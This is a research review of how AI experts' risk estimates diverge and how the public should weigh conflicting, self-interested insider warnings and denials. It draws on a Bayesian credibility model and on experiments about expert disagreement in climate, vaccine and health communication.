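Some of the disagreement about danger comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. In May and June 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progressed slowly by 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous powerful AI is and still give very different values of P(doom) because one expects it sooner.

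### What to do about it

AI researchers agree more about prioritizing safety research than about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the objection that rivals would race ahead.

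Whether researchers expect AGI is a poor guide to whether they want to slow it down. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or control as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These are group averages, so the worried people may not be the same ones who want speed.

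AI experts' views also differ by employer. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,013 US experts conducted between August and October 2024. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

### Experts and the public

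Pew also surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, and found that experts were much more hopeful than the public.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
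| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Both groups also worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far. Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so many of the experts do not build AI. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, and their percentages describe only those who replied.

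Much of the gap between AI researchers and the public is about benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the UK public, and both groups picked disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. But 36% of the public thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports how 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public rated possible effects of AI. In their overall judgements, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it a third as much.

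Experts sometimes expect worse outcomes than the public does. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance.

### How typical the famous insiders are

Surveys mainly reach people who publish. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the questionnaire was available only in English. Engineers at the leading companies, who see the newest models first, may publish little, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect growing secrecy to make them harder to reach. Other panels define expertise broadly. For example, 157 of the 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were economists or think-tank researchers. Even the 2023 survey left out the main conferences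 on AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained to Scientific American.

Most people invited to take these surveys don't respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. Grace found that women were about a third less likely than the average invitee to take part in the 2023 survey, and that they expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also under-represented, but they expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher risk estimates. These gaps bias the results in opposite directions, and no one can fully measure the effect of people like Dietterich who refuse because they dislike the questions.

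With those limits, the insiders the public hears most are a poor sample of the field. Company leaders expect advanced AI much sooner than most researchers do. Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate of the danger is above the median but well within the usual range, although it covers thirty years and most of the survey questions set no deadline. The highest estimates are much rarer. Klainerman lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. More researchers are close to LeCun's dismissal of the danger. In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, though that includes people who said 3% and would not call the worry nonsense. About as many of the 2023 respondents wanted slower progress as wanted faster progress,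 so neither Amodei's call for a slower pace nor the opposition to it is a fringe position.

Researchers are also more torn than the public debate suggests. In a 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many researchers both hope for large benefits and fear catastrophe, as Amodei does when he promises new medicines and warns of disaster in the same essay, though readers may see a contradiction. In a survey by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

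## Theory of what a listener can infer from conflicting statements

Most people don't read surveys of researchers and are more likely to hear one insider warn of a danger and another deny it, each with something to gain. Bayes' rule gives how much such statements should change a reasonable person's belief in the danger. The person expresses that belief as odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9) and multiplies the odds by a statement's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

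### How much one warning should count

Suppose AI either is or is not heading for catastrophe, and an insider either warns of it or denies it. With probability r, the insider reports an honest judgement, which is right with probability a. Otherwise, the insider says whatever serves their interest, warning with probability m regardless of the truth. The probability r measures honesty and a measures competence, the two parts of source credibility.

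If the danger is real, the chance of hearing a warning is ra + (1 − r)m. If it isn't, an honest insider warns only by mistake, and the chance is r(1 − a) + (1 − r)m. The likelihood ratio of a warning is therefore:

(ra + (1 − r)m) / (r(1 − a) + (1 − r)m)

A listener might start with a 10% belief in the danger, think honest insiders are right 80% of the time, and give each insider a 50% chance of being honest. Let m be the chance that a dishonest insider gives a warning, whether or not the danger is real. If warnings benefit the speaker, m might be 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 0.85/0.55, or 1.55, and a warning raises the listener's belief to about 15%. If warnings harm the speaker, m might be 0.1, which gives a ratio of 0.45/0.15, or 3, and raises belief to 25%. A warning from an insider the listener was sure was honest would have a ratio of 4 and raise belief to about 31%.

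People who call warnings marketing are therefore making a claim about m. Two listeners could agree about Amodei's competence and general honesty but end up ten points apart after reading the September essay because they disagree about whether a slowdown would help or hurt Anthropic.

A denial works the same way in reverse. An insider who gains by reassuring people, as a chip seller might, denies the danger 90% of the time when speaking from self-interest. That denial has a ratio of 0.55/0.85, or 0.65. It exactly cancels a warning from someone who gained by giving it, returning the listener's belief to 10%. If the warning came from someone who lost by giving it, the denial lowers belief from 25% to about 18%.

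These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r, a or m for AI insiders, but the formula's structure is standard. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two leading models of the same kind. In one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source never errs and an unreliable one answers at random, possibly with a lean towards one answer. Setting a to 1 in the formula above gives their model, with m as the lean. Some evidence suggests that people weigh testimony roughly this way. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues treated a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as separate quantities, much like r and a, and their model fitted people's ratings of a defendant's guilt well in two small studies.

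### How trust changes along with belief

A listener who isn't sure whether a speaker is honest can use a statement to learn about the speaker's honesty as well as the claim. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. This should make you very slightly more confident that the Earth is flat, and it should also make you think the speaker is less reliable.

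A listener who sees a 10% chance that the danger from AI is real expects an honest insider to warn of it only 26% of the time, and an insider who profits from warnings to do so 90% of the time. A warning therefore lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is honest from 50% to 22%. If the warning goes against the speaker's own interests, the estimate rises to 72% instead, because a self-interested speaker would seldom have given it.

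| What the listener hears | Belief in the danger | Trust in the warner | Trust in the denier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Warning that pays the speaker | 15% | 22% | 50% |
| Warning that costs the speaker | 25% | 72% | 50% |
| Warning that pays, and a denial that pays | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Warning that costs, and a denial that pays | 18% | 71% | 42% |

In the fourth row, the listener's belief ends where it started, but the listener trusts both speakers less. A poll about the danger alone would find no effect. But if the same person later warned of an unrelated danger that the listener also thought 10% likely at first, the listener's belief would rise to between 11% and 12%, instead of 15%.

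Most of that lost trust comes from each speaker saying what suited them. The contradiction itself accounts for only about one percentage point per speaker, because the listener expects honest experts to disagree fairly often. Two honest insiders who are each right 80% of the time will contradict each other 32% of the time. A listener who thinks real experts never err would have to conclude that at least one of the two is not an honest expert. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) describes a similar case, in which two doctors give conflicting reports about a patient. They cannot both be experts on the condition, and the conflict alone doesn't show which one is wrong. But a fully reliable source has already contradicted one of them about another patient, so the listener should distrust that doctor. Listeners can check insiders' forecasts of AI capabilities by a given year in a similar way, but they can't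 check forecasts of extinction, at least not in time to be useful.

Trust also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. A listener who starts out 60% confident that a warning is true, then hears the warning and a denial that each benefit their speaker, stays at 60% but trusts the warner (36%) more than the denier (30%). A listener who starts at 10% trusts the denier more. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, yet each puts more trust in the speaker they already agreed with. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that a form of confirmation bias arises in this way without any error of logic.

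Noor and Yang also prove a more general result about a listener who keeps most of the usual standards of consistent reasoning but does not completely trust the source's account of how its signals arise. Such a listener must reason as if the signal came partly from the stated process and partly from some other one. In their example, someone gets a text from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling texts often, the request is probably real, but if the sibling almost never texts, a scam is the better explanation.

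Extreme claims about AI could meet the same suspicion. Suppose honest insiders would announce near-certain doom 8% of the time if the danger were real and 2% if it were not, while attention-seekers would announce it 90% of the time whether or not the danger were real. The announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 4 if listeners knew the speaker was honest. With r at 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.07, and belief in the danger rises from 10% to less than 11%. An extreme warning can therefore persuade people less than a moderate one.

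### What the model leaves out

The calculations above treat speakers as independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* states the assumption that what other sources report does not affect a source's own report. But AI insiders read one another, work for one another and sign the same letters. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.55, would raise a listener's belief from 10% to about 90%. If nine of the ten people were repeating what the tenth had told them, the listener's belief should rise only to about 15%. The public can rarely tell which case applies, and the same problem affects ten denials from people who all own shares in chipmakers.

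The model also has only two kinds of speaker, honest judges and people who follow their interests. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) attributes the bold claims of AI researchers partly to opportunism, but also to vague theory and the speakers' worldviews. A sincere believer defending a worldview is honest in the sense of r, but might warn regardless of the evidence, as a self-interested speaker does. A listener who looks only for financial motives would give that warning too much weight.

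Real statements also don't always fit into "warn" or "deny". A figure like Hinton's 10 to 20% can raise one listener's estimate and lower another's. In the model every insider speaks, but in practice many stay silent.

No speaker in the model lies systematically, so a denial can never make people more afraid. Merdes and colleagues describe another model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a listener can come to treat a source as reliably wrong. Such a listener would take a chip seller's "0% chance" as a reason to worry. Evidence that people who distrust a company become more worried after it reassures them would support Olsson's model.

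*Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) proposes that people depart from Bayes' rule by "double-dipping": they first use a statement to judge the expert's credibility, then use that revised credibility to interpret the same statement. In the example above, a double-dipping listener would move only to about 12% after the warning that benefits its speaker, and to 28% after the one that hurts its speaker. After hearing a warning and a denial that each benefit their speaker, this listener would be at about 8%, slightly less worried than at the start. The working-paper version by Hsiaw and Cheng predicts that first impressions of an expert's credibility last, and that too little trust is hard to undo. If so, a company head whom people first hear described as a salesman may never regain their trust, even by giving a warning that hurts the company head's own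 interests.

Merdes and colleagues compare two models of how to learn whether a source is reliable when most of the evidence is the source's own reports. They conclude from their simulations that neither model solves this problem. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. A listener who accepts this argument might reasonably ignore both insiders and ask what most researchers think.

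The model still makes predictions that experiments can test. The same warning should persuade people more when it goes against the speaker's interests than when it serves them. A denial should reduce the effect of a warning, so people who read both should never be more alarmed than people who read only the warning. When insiders contradict each other, people's trust in them should often change more than their beliefs about AI.

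### Group identity as a filter

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) argue that members of the public disagree sharply about facts on which scientists largely agree because of cultural cognition, the tendency to form perceptions of risk that fit one's values. Both sides may respect science, but each is more likely to regard scientists as experts if they support its position.

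The idea comes from an older anthropological theory, summarised in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. The theory classifies people's outlooks partly by how strongly they feel bound to a group. People with weak ties lean towards competitive individualism. Individualists tend to doubt dangers that would justify restricting business, while people with a more egalitarian outlook tend to believe they are real.

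This filter's effect on people's views of AI is hard to predict. Individualists might dismiss Amodei's warning because it comes with a request for regulation, or believe it because it comes from a successful entrepreneur. Egalitarians might welcome it as a reason to restrain powerful companies, or dismiss it as company hype. Party cues are clearer, since President Trump has rejected new AI rules.

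A gap between Democrats and Republicans after hearing the same exchange would not be enough to establish cultural cognition. The two groups may have started with different beliefs, and the Bayesian listeners at 10% and 60% also came to trust different speakers. Researchers would need to compare people who held different values but, before the message, gave the same probability of danger and trusted the speaker equally. If those people then moved apart, cultural cognition would be the better explanation. Another good test would be to change the speaker's apparent politics while keeping the words identical. Researchers would need to measure trust before the message, because otherwise they could explain almost any reaction by assuming that the listener's trust was high or low.

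Cultural cognition theory is controversial even in the fields where it began. Sander van der Linden and colleagues write in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), a reply to Kahan, that the theory predicts messages about scientific consensus will polarise people further, and that this has largely failed to happen. They were defending their own research on such messages against Kahan's criticism, so the experiments are a better guide than either side's summary.

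### Fear as a shortcut

People may also judge a risk by how it makes them feel, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. A story about machines killing everyone is easy to picture and unpleasant to think about, while a denial gives listeners nothing to picture. On this account, listeners remember the warning longer than the denial, and who gave the warning matters little.

If fear shapes people's estimates of AI risk, a vivid warning should raise those estimates more than a dry one from the same speaker that gives the same probability. A frightening message should also lower their estimates of AI's benefits, even if it does not mention them, because the same bad feeling affects both judgements. A listener who followed Bayes' rule would lower their estimate of the benefits only if they already thought that dangerous technologies are less useful.

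A warning can also outweigh a denial for ordinary Bayesian reasons. In the worked example, when the speaker lost something by giving the warning, the listener's belief was still 18% after the denial. A fair test of whether fear gives warnings extra weight therefore has to give the warner and the denier equal stakes and credentials. Researchers should also ask people for a probability, because how worried people are depends on both how likely and how serious they think the outcome is.

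### The certainty trough

These accounts all concern the listener, while *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) concerns the speakers. MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles, argued that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are those who are committed to it and use the results without producing them. The people who produce the knowledge see its weak points and have some doubts. Uncertainty is highest among people who are alienated from the institutions involved or who favour a rival technology. Uncertainty therefore dips at the middle distance from where the knowledge is produced, which gives the trough its name.

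The politics of missiles shows why the confidence of people far from a technology is a poor guide to the facts. According to notes from an academic discussion group, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964, had long been sceptical of missiles and made their supposed accuracy a campaign issue. He used technical uncertainty to support a policy position he already held.

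In AI, the trough would put the people who train and test models on its near side, and investors, executives and enthusiasts at the bottom, where uncertainty is lowest. If the people at the bottom also do most of the talking in public, both sides of the public disagreement will sound more certain than they do among researchers. The earlier finding that company leaders expect advanced AI much sooner than most researchers do is compatible with this, but a person can make an early forecast with little confidence, so the right measure of certainty is how wide a range people give. The trough would gain support if, on the same question, researchers who build the models gave wider ranges than executives and investors who rely on their work, and outsiders hostile to the industry gave the widest ranges.

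Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, and found problems with the idea. The producers of the models were hard to separate from the users, and the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the models' shortcomings. The boundary is blurred at AI companies too. Amodei, for example, is a former researcher who now depends on reports from his staff. If Lahsen's finding carries over, outside testers may sometimes judge a model better than the people who built it.

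## Experiments in other fields on how people react when experts disagree

Since the 1990s, psychologists and communication researchers have tested predictions like those of the Bayesian model, using the topics of climate change, vaccines, cancer screening, food and economics. Applying their results to AI is an inference that is safer for some results than for others.

Most of these researchers report an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If a message has an effect of 0.5, the average person who read it scores higher than about 69% of those who did not, compared with 54% for an effect of 0.1. On a yes-or-no poll question that splits the public evenly, an effect of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points.

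### Dissent and support for policy

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran two experiments with 3,331 people in total. They told people that different shares of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, agreed about an environmental policy, and concluded that even modest dissent lowers public support.

That conclusion does not hold for everyone. According to Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, support rose with agreement only among people who already trusted scientists. Among people with little trust, more agreement lowered support, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. People could react similarly to AI insiders. When Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it, trusting listeners could take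 the agreement of three rivals as strong evidence, while suspicious listeners could see a cartel forming.

### One quotation from each side

Reporters often quote one expert on each side of a dispute. Readers who also learn how many experts hold each view should be able to correct for this. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether they do.

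In three experiments with about 800 Americans, Koehler showed people how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, and asked them to estimate its overall score on a review website. Some people also read labeled excerpts from the best and worst reviews. The excerpts gave almost no information beyond the counts, but people who read them distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 in two of the experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where people had to pay attention to the excerpts because they were asked to rate each one. In that experiment, the excerpts also lowered people's estimates of how much the critics agreed in general, by about one standard deviation.

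Koehler then used real votes by a panel of leading US economists. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also saw a comment from an economist on each side.

| Statement | Economists who agreed | Economists who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 2% |
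| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 36% |

The pair of comments made economists seem much less united on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but made little difference on the other two statements. On the high-agreement statements, people who read the comments were also less inclined to say that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The order of the comments affected answers to this question, with endorsement averaging 3.25 out of 5 when the economist who agreed with the statement came first and 2.87 when the economist who disagreed came first.

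Koehler measured what people thought about the experts, and mostly avoided subjects on which participants had strong opinions. Other researchers have found similar effects on more contentious subjects. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (Northwestern University, 2022) reports that balanced coverage of climate change can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, and that a statement of the broader expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's results suggest that such statements help but don't solve the problem, because quotations distorted his participants' judgement even when they had exact figures in front of them. He cites an experiment on vaccines and autism in which such figures worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

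### Telling people that experts agree

A consensus message states what share of experts agree on a point. The best-known is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Most people underestimate this figure. In a survey experiment (Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2016, *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*), people who learned how widely scientists agree were more likely to say that climate change was happening and that humans had caused it.

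The gateway belief model describes how such messages might work. People first correct their estimate of how many scientists agree. Their own beliefs and worries then change a little, and those changes together increase their support for public action.

The largest international test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Its 10,527 participants read either a control text, a message that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change, or that message plus a statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Before reading, participants estimated on average that 85% of scientists agree on human-caused climate change.

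| Outcome | Effect (d) | Share of the control group that the average reader scored above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect shrinks at each step away from the message, and the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. The samples came largely from social media, and 68% of participants had a university degree, so many had little left to learn. Two earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found a similar pattern. One pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, and found that consensus messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by a little over half a standard deviation and changed personal beliefs by about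 a tenth of one.

Adding the 88% figure did not change belief in a crisis, worry or support for action. Participants had already guessed 84%, so they learned little from the figure. The research team also suggests that 88% leaves enough dissent to make the message unconvincing.

Critics of the gateway model, such as Kahan, expect messages about scientific agreement to polarise people with different values. The 27-country results are evidence against this. Right-leaning people and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of agreement more than others did, mainly because they started further from the truth. Aklin and Urpelainen's experiments found a backlash among distrustful people, but they measured support for policy rather than estimates of agreement. A distrustful person can accept that nearly all scientists agree and still be no keener on the policy those scientists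 recommend.

The chain's effect on policy support is less certain. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that highlighting scientific consensus increases support for public action. The 27-country test found no direct effect on support, but its design did not allow a test of the chain itself. Both conclusions could be right if the chain's effect is real but tiny. Statistical tests of a chain are also weaker evidence than the experiments they draw on, because the experiments randomly assign who reads the message but not whose beliefs change. The link between belief and policy support may therefore partly reflect other differences between people.

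In a 2014 experiment with 1,329 Americans, drawing attention to the politicisation of climate science undermined a consensus statement among nearly all partisans. Explaining what "scientific consensus" means before stating it corrected misconceptions about genetically modified food but was less effective for climate change, according to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*.

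### Contradictory health advice

People regularly hear in health news that a food or a test is good for them and later that it isn't. Gustafson and Rice summarise several experiments on how this affects people. In a 2015 experiment by Chang, 120 students read health news with contradictory research findings. They thought less of health research, found it less credible and were less inclined to follow health advice. In 2017, Jensen and colleagues found in a study of 880 adults that disagreement about cancer research increased both backlash against health advice and fatalism, the feeling that nothing a person does will prevent cancer. In 2019, Nagler and colleagues found in a representative sample of 1,474 people that conflicting information about mammography made attitudes less favourable and produced more negative emotions.

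Fatalism is another reaction, not included in the earlier list of five. A person who decides that everything causes cancer has stopped looking for something to do about it, without being reassured. People who hear insiders argue for years about whether AI will kill everyone could respond the same way. A survey that measures only how worried people are would not detect this.

Vaccine experiments show that disagreement among experts can also push people's views further apart. Nan and Daily gave 338 students an account of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety. Students who already supported vaccines became more supportive, and students who opposed them became less supportive.

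Disagreement lowers concern in some fields and raises it in others, depending on what the experts were claiming. Dissent from climate scientists' warnings makes the danger seem less certain, while dissent from vaccine scientists' assurances of safety makes vaccines seem more dangerous. In a 2007 experiment on genetically modified food with 159 adults, disagreement raised perceived risk when it involved government agencies. AI insiders both warn of danger and offer assurances of safety. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary product that its makers call safe may hear Amodei's warning as the dissent and become more worried, while someone who already expects catastrophe may hear Huang's denial as the dissent and become less worried.

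### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

Experts can express uncertainty without contradicting each other. They may give a range or a probability, which Gustafson and Rice call technical uncertainty, or admit that they lack evidence. They may also caution that science can change. Gustafson and Rice sorted 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in all, by the kind of uncertainty people read about.

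Disagreement among experts was the most harmful type of uncertainty in Gustafson and Rice's review. Seventeen of the 48 publications reported that it lowered belief, credibility or perceived certainty. Gustafson and Rice write that none found a positive effect, but their table lists one exception, a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, though they may still affect trust and perceived expertise differently. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards included in the review, officials who gave a range seemed more trustworthy but less expert.

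This count shows the direction of the effects but not their size. Many of the experiments were small, and the effects look weaker in larger studies. Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on more than 2,200 people and found no significant effects except occasional small negative effects of disagreement, which appeared for climate change but not for food labelling or machinery hazards.

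Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, measured effect sizes across 71 studies with 62,895 participants. Disagreement made people see a subject as more uncertain, with an effect of 0.41, but its effect on their attitudes was only −0.12. Its effect on credibility was −0.08, which could be due to chance. Ranges and probabilities lowered attitudes by 0.15, about as much as disagreement did, though that estimate rests on only three comparisons. The claim that disagreement does more harm than technical uncertainty is therefore less secure than it looked in 2020. Both reviews support the conclusion that people notice disagreement and that, on average, a single exposure has a small negative effect on their attitudes.

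The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to AI, because experts had to advise the public while still learning about the virus. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) points out that decisions about a new disease cannot wait for certainty. Guo and colleagues suggest that pandemic studies may be one reason their results differ from the earlier review. Some recent experiments have found that opposing scientific views raise credibility or improve attitudes. A multi-country study found that numerical uncertainty reduced credibility much more in South Korea than elsewhere, so an average across countries can hide an effect in one of them.

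Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found no effect. This seems to conflict with the fall in trust in scientists from 39% to 23% during the pandemic. Guo and colleagues present the fall as a response to the uncertainties scientists faced. But the same years brought lockdowns, school closures and political fights over vaccines, and a poll cannot separate their effects from that of uncertainty. Hundreds of uncertain messages may also reduce trust even if a single one does not.

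### How people explain expert disagreement

Someone who hears two experts disagree may conclude that one is incompetent, that one is biased, or that the question is hard. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 Americans to each rate seven of 56 forecasts, such as the unemployment rate in six months or whether most cancers will be curable in 50 years. Participants rated how often experts disagree about each forecast, how complex and random its subject is, and how competent, biased and knowledgeable the experts are. The researchers then looked for the ratings that best predicted perceived disagreement.

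Perceived disagreement was associated with doubts about the experts' competence among people who scored lower on reasoning tests and among those who said they knew little about a subject. Among people who said they knew more, it was associated with suspicion of bias from money or ideology. Only the group with higher reasoning scores linked disagreement to complexity and randomness, and they also suspected bias.

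This was a survey, so it cannot show that disagreement caused the suspicion. People may instead expect biased experts to disagree more. The ratings explained 46% of the variation in perceived disagreement among participants with higher reasoning scores but only 11% among those with lower scores, so the lower-scoring group's opinions of experts evidently depend on much else. Participants also did not say why they thought experts disagree. When Americans were asked this directly in an earlier study, 55% chose all three explanations offered, which were incompetence, self-interest and lack of knowledge.

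Even so, the survey is unusually relevant to AI because it asked about forecasts, and people's ratings did not depend on whether the forecast was for six months or 50 years ahead. If the pattern holds for AI, people who follow AI news most closely will be the most likely to attribute the quarrel between Amodei and Huang to their business interests. Better-informed listeners would then trust the speakers less, even though much of the disagreement among researchers comes from real uncertainty and different definitions.

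### What carries over to AI

Climate change is a poor model for AI risk because AI researchers have no comparable consensus. The 97% figure describes agreement among climate scientists that humans are causing the warming already under way. The nearest equivalent for AI is researchers' personal forecasts, which varied widely in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction doesn't establish a consensus either, because a list of signatories doesn't show what share of the field agrees with them.

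A consensus message about AI could therefore mislead people even if its numbers are accurate. From the same 2023 survey, a campaigner could report that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and a company could report that 68% think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Both statements are true of the people who answered, but each would suggest agreement that the full results do not support.

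The most defensible consensus message is that 70% of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but that is well below the levels of agreement that have persuaded people about climate change. If the 27-country team is right that 88% may be too low to convince anyone, a 70% message might even draw attention to the disagreement. Researchers could test this by showing people the actual distribution of answers instead of a single percentage.

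The economists in Koehler's experiments are a closer parallel to AI researchers than climate scientists are. AI researchers are as divided about the risk of human extinction from AI as those economists were about automation and wages, so quoting a worried insider next to a dismissive one may do little to distort the public's picture of expert opinion on that question. Distortion is more likely on points where most researchers agree, such as the value of safety research, because a reader who sees only the disagreement may assume that they agree on nothing. Participants in Koehler's experiments also had an exact count of expert opinion to correct their impressions, which people reading about AI seldom have.

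The experiments on ranges and probabilities are mildly encouraging for insiders who want to be candid about uncertainty. In five experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, with 5,633 participants, expressing uncertainty in vague words slightly reduced trust in the source, but expressing it in numbers did not. Hinton's "10 to 20%" is numerical, so giving it may reduce trust in him very little. But if another insider gives a figure of zero the same week, the audience again sees experts disagreeing.

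Most of these experiments also differ from the way the public hears AI insiders. A television viewer might hear Amodei one week and Huang the next, each with an obvious stake in the answer, whereas Gustafson and Rice counted only experiments that put the uncertainty inside a single message. They left out an experiment by Jensen and Hurley that came closer because it used pairs of news articles. Conflict between the articles reduced credibility when the subject was dioxin in sewage sludge and increased it when the subject was returning wolves to populated areas. Jensen and Hurley suggested that people find uncertainty acceptable on some subjects and not on others. The climate and vaccine research doesn't indicate which kind of subject AI is.

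## Experiments on speakers with a stake or who ignore their own warnings

Amodei and Huang both run companies that gain or lose from what the public believes about AI. Researchers test how much such facts matter by keeping a message the same and changing what the audience knows about the speaker. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), an early experiment, found that people discounted material from sources they thought untrustworthy. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, found that highly credible sources usually persuade more than less credible ones, although high credibility can sometimes be a liability.

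People may not separate the two parts of credibility, competence and honesty, when they judge a stranger. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked nearly 1,000 Americans to rate a fictional scientist on seven qualities, including competence, expertise, honesty and sincerity. The ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one score. People who doubt a speaker's honesty may therefore also doubt the speaker's expertise, though perhaps less so if the speaker heads a famous AI company.

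### Arguing against one's own interest

In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to the textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*. Psychologists' explanation of such results is much like the Bayesian one. Self-interest cannot account for the criminal's position, so listeners are more likely to conclude that the facts support it.

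*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested this explanation in 1978. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could clean up quickly and risk financial trouble, or clean up gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied whether the lawyer had past ties to industry or to environmental groups, and whether the lawyer spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and tourism businesses.

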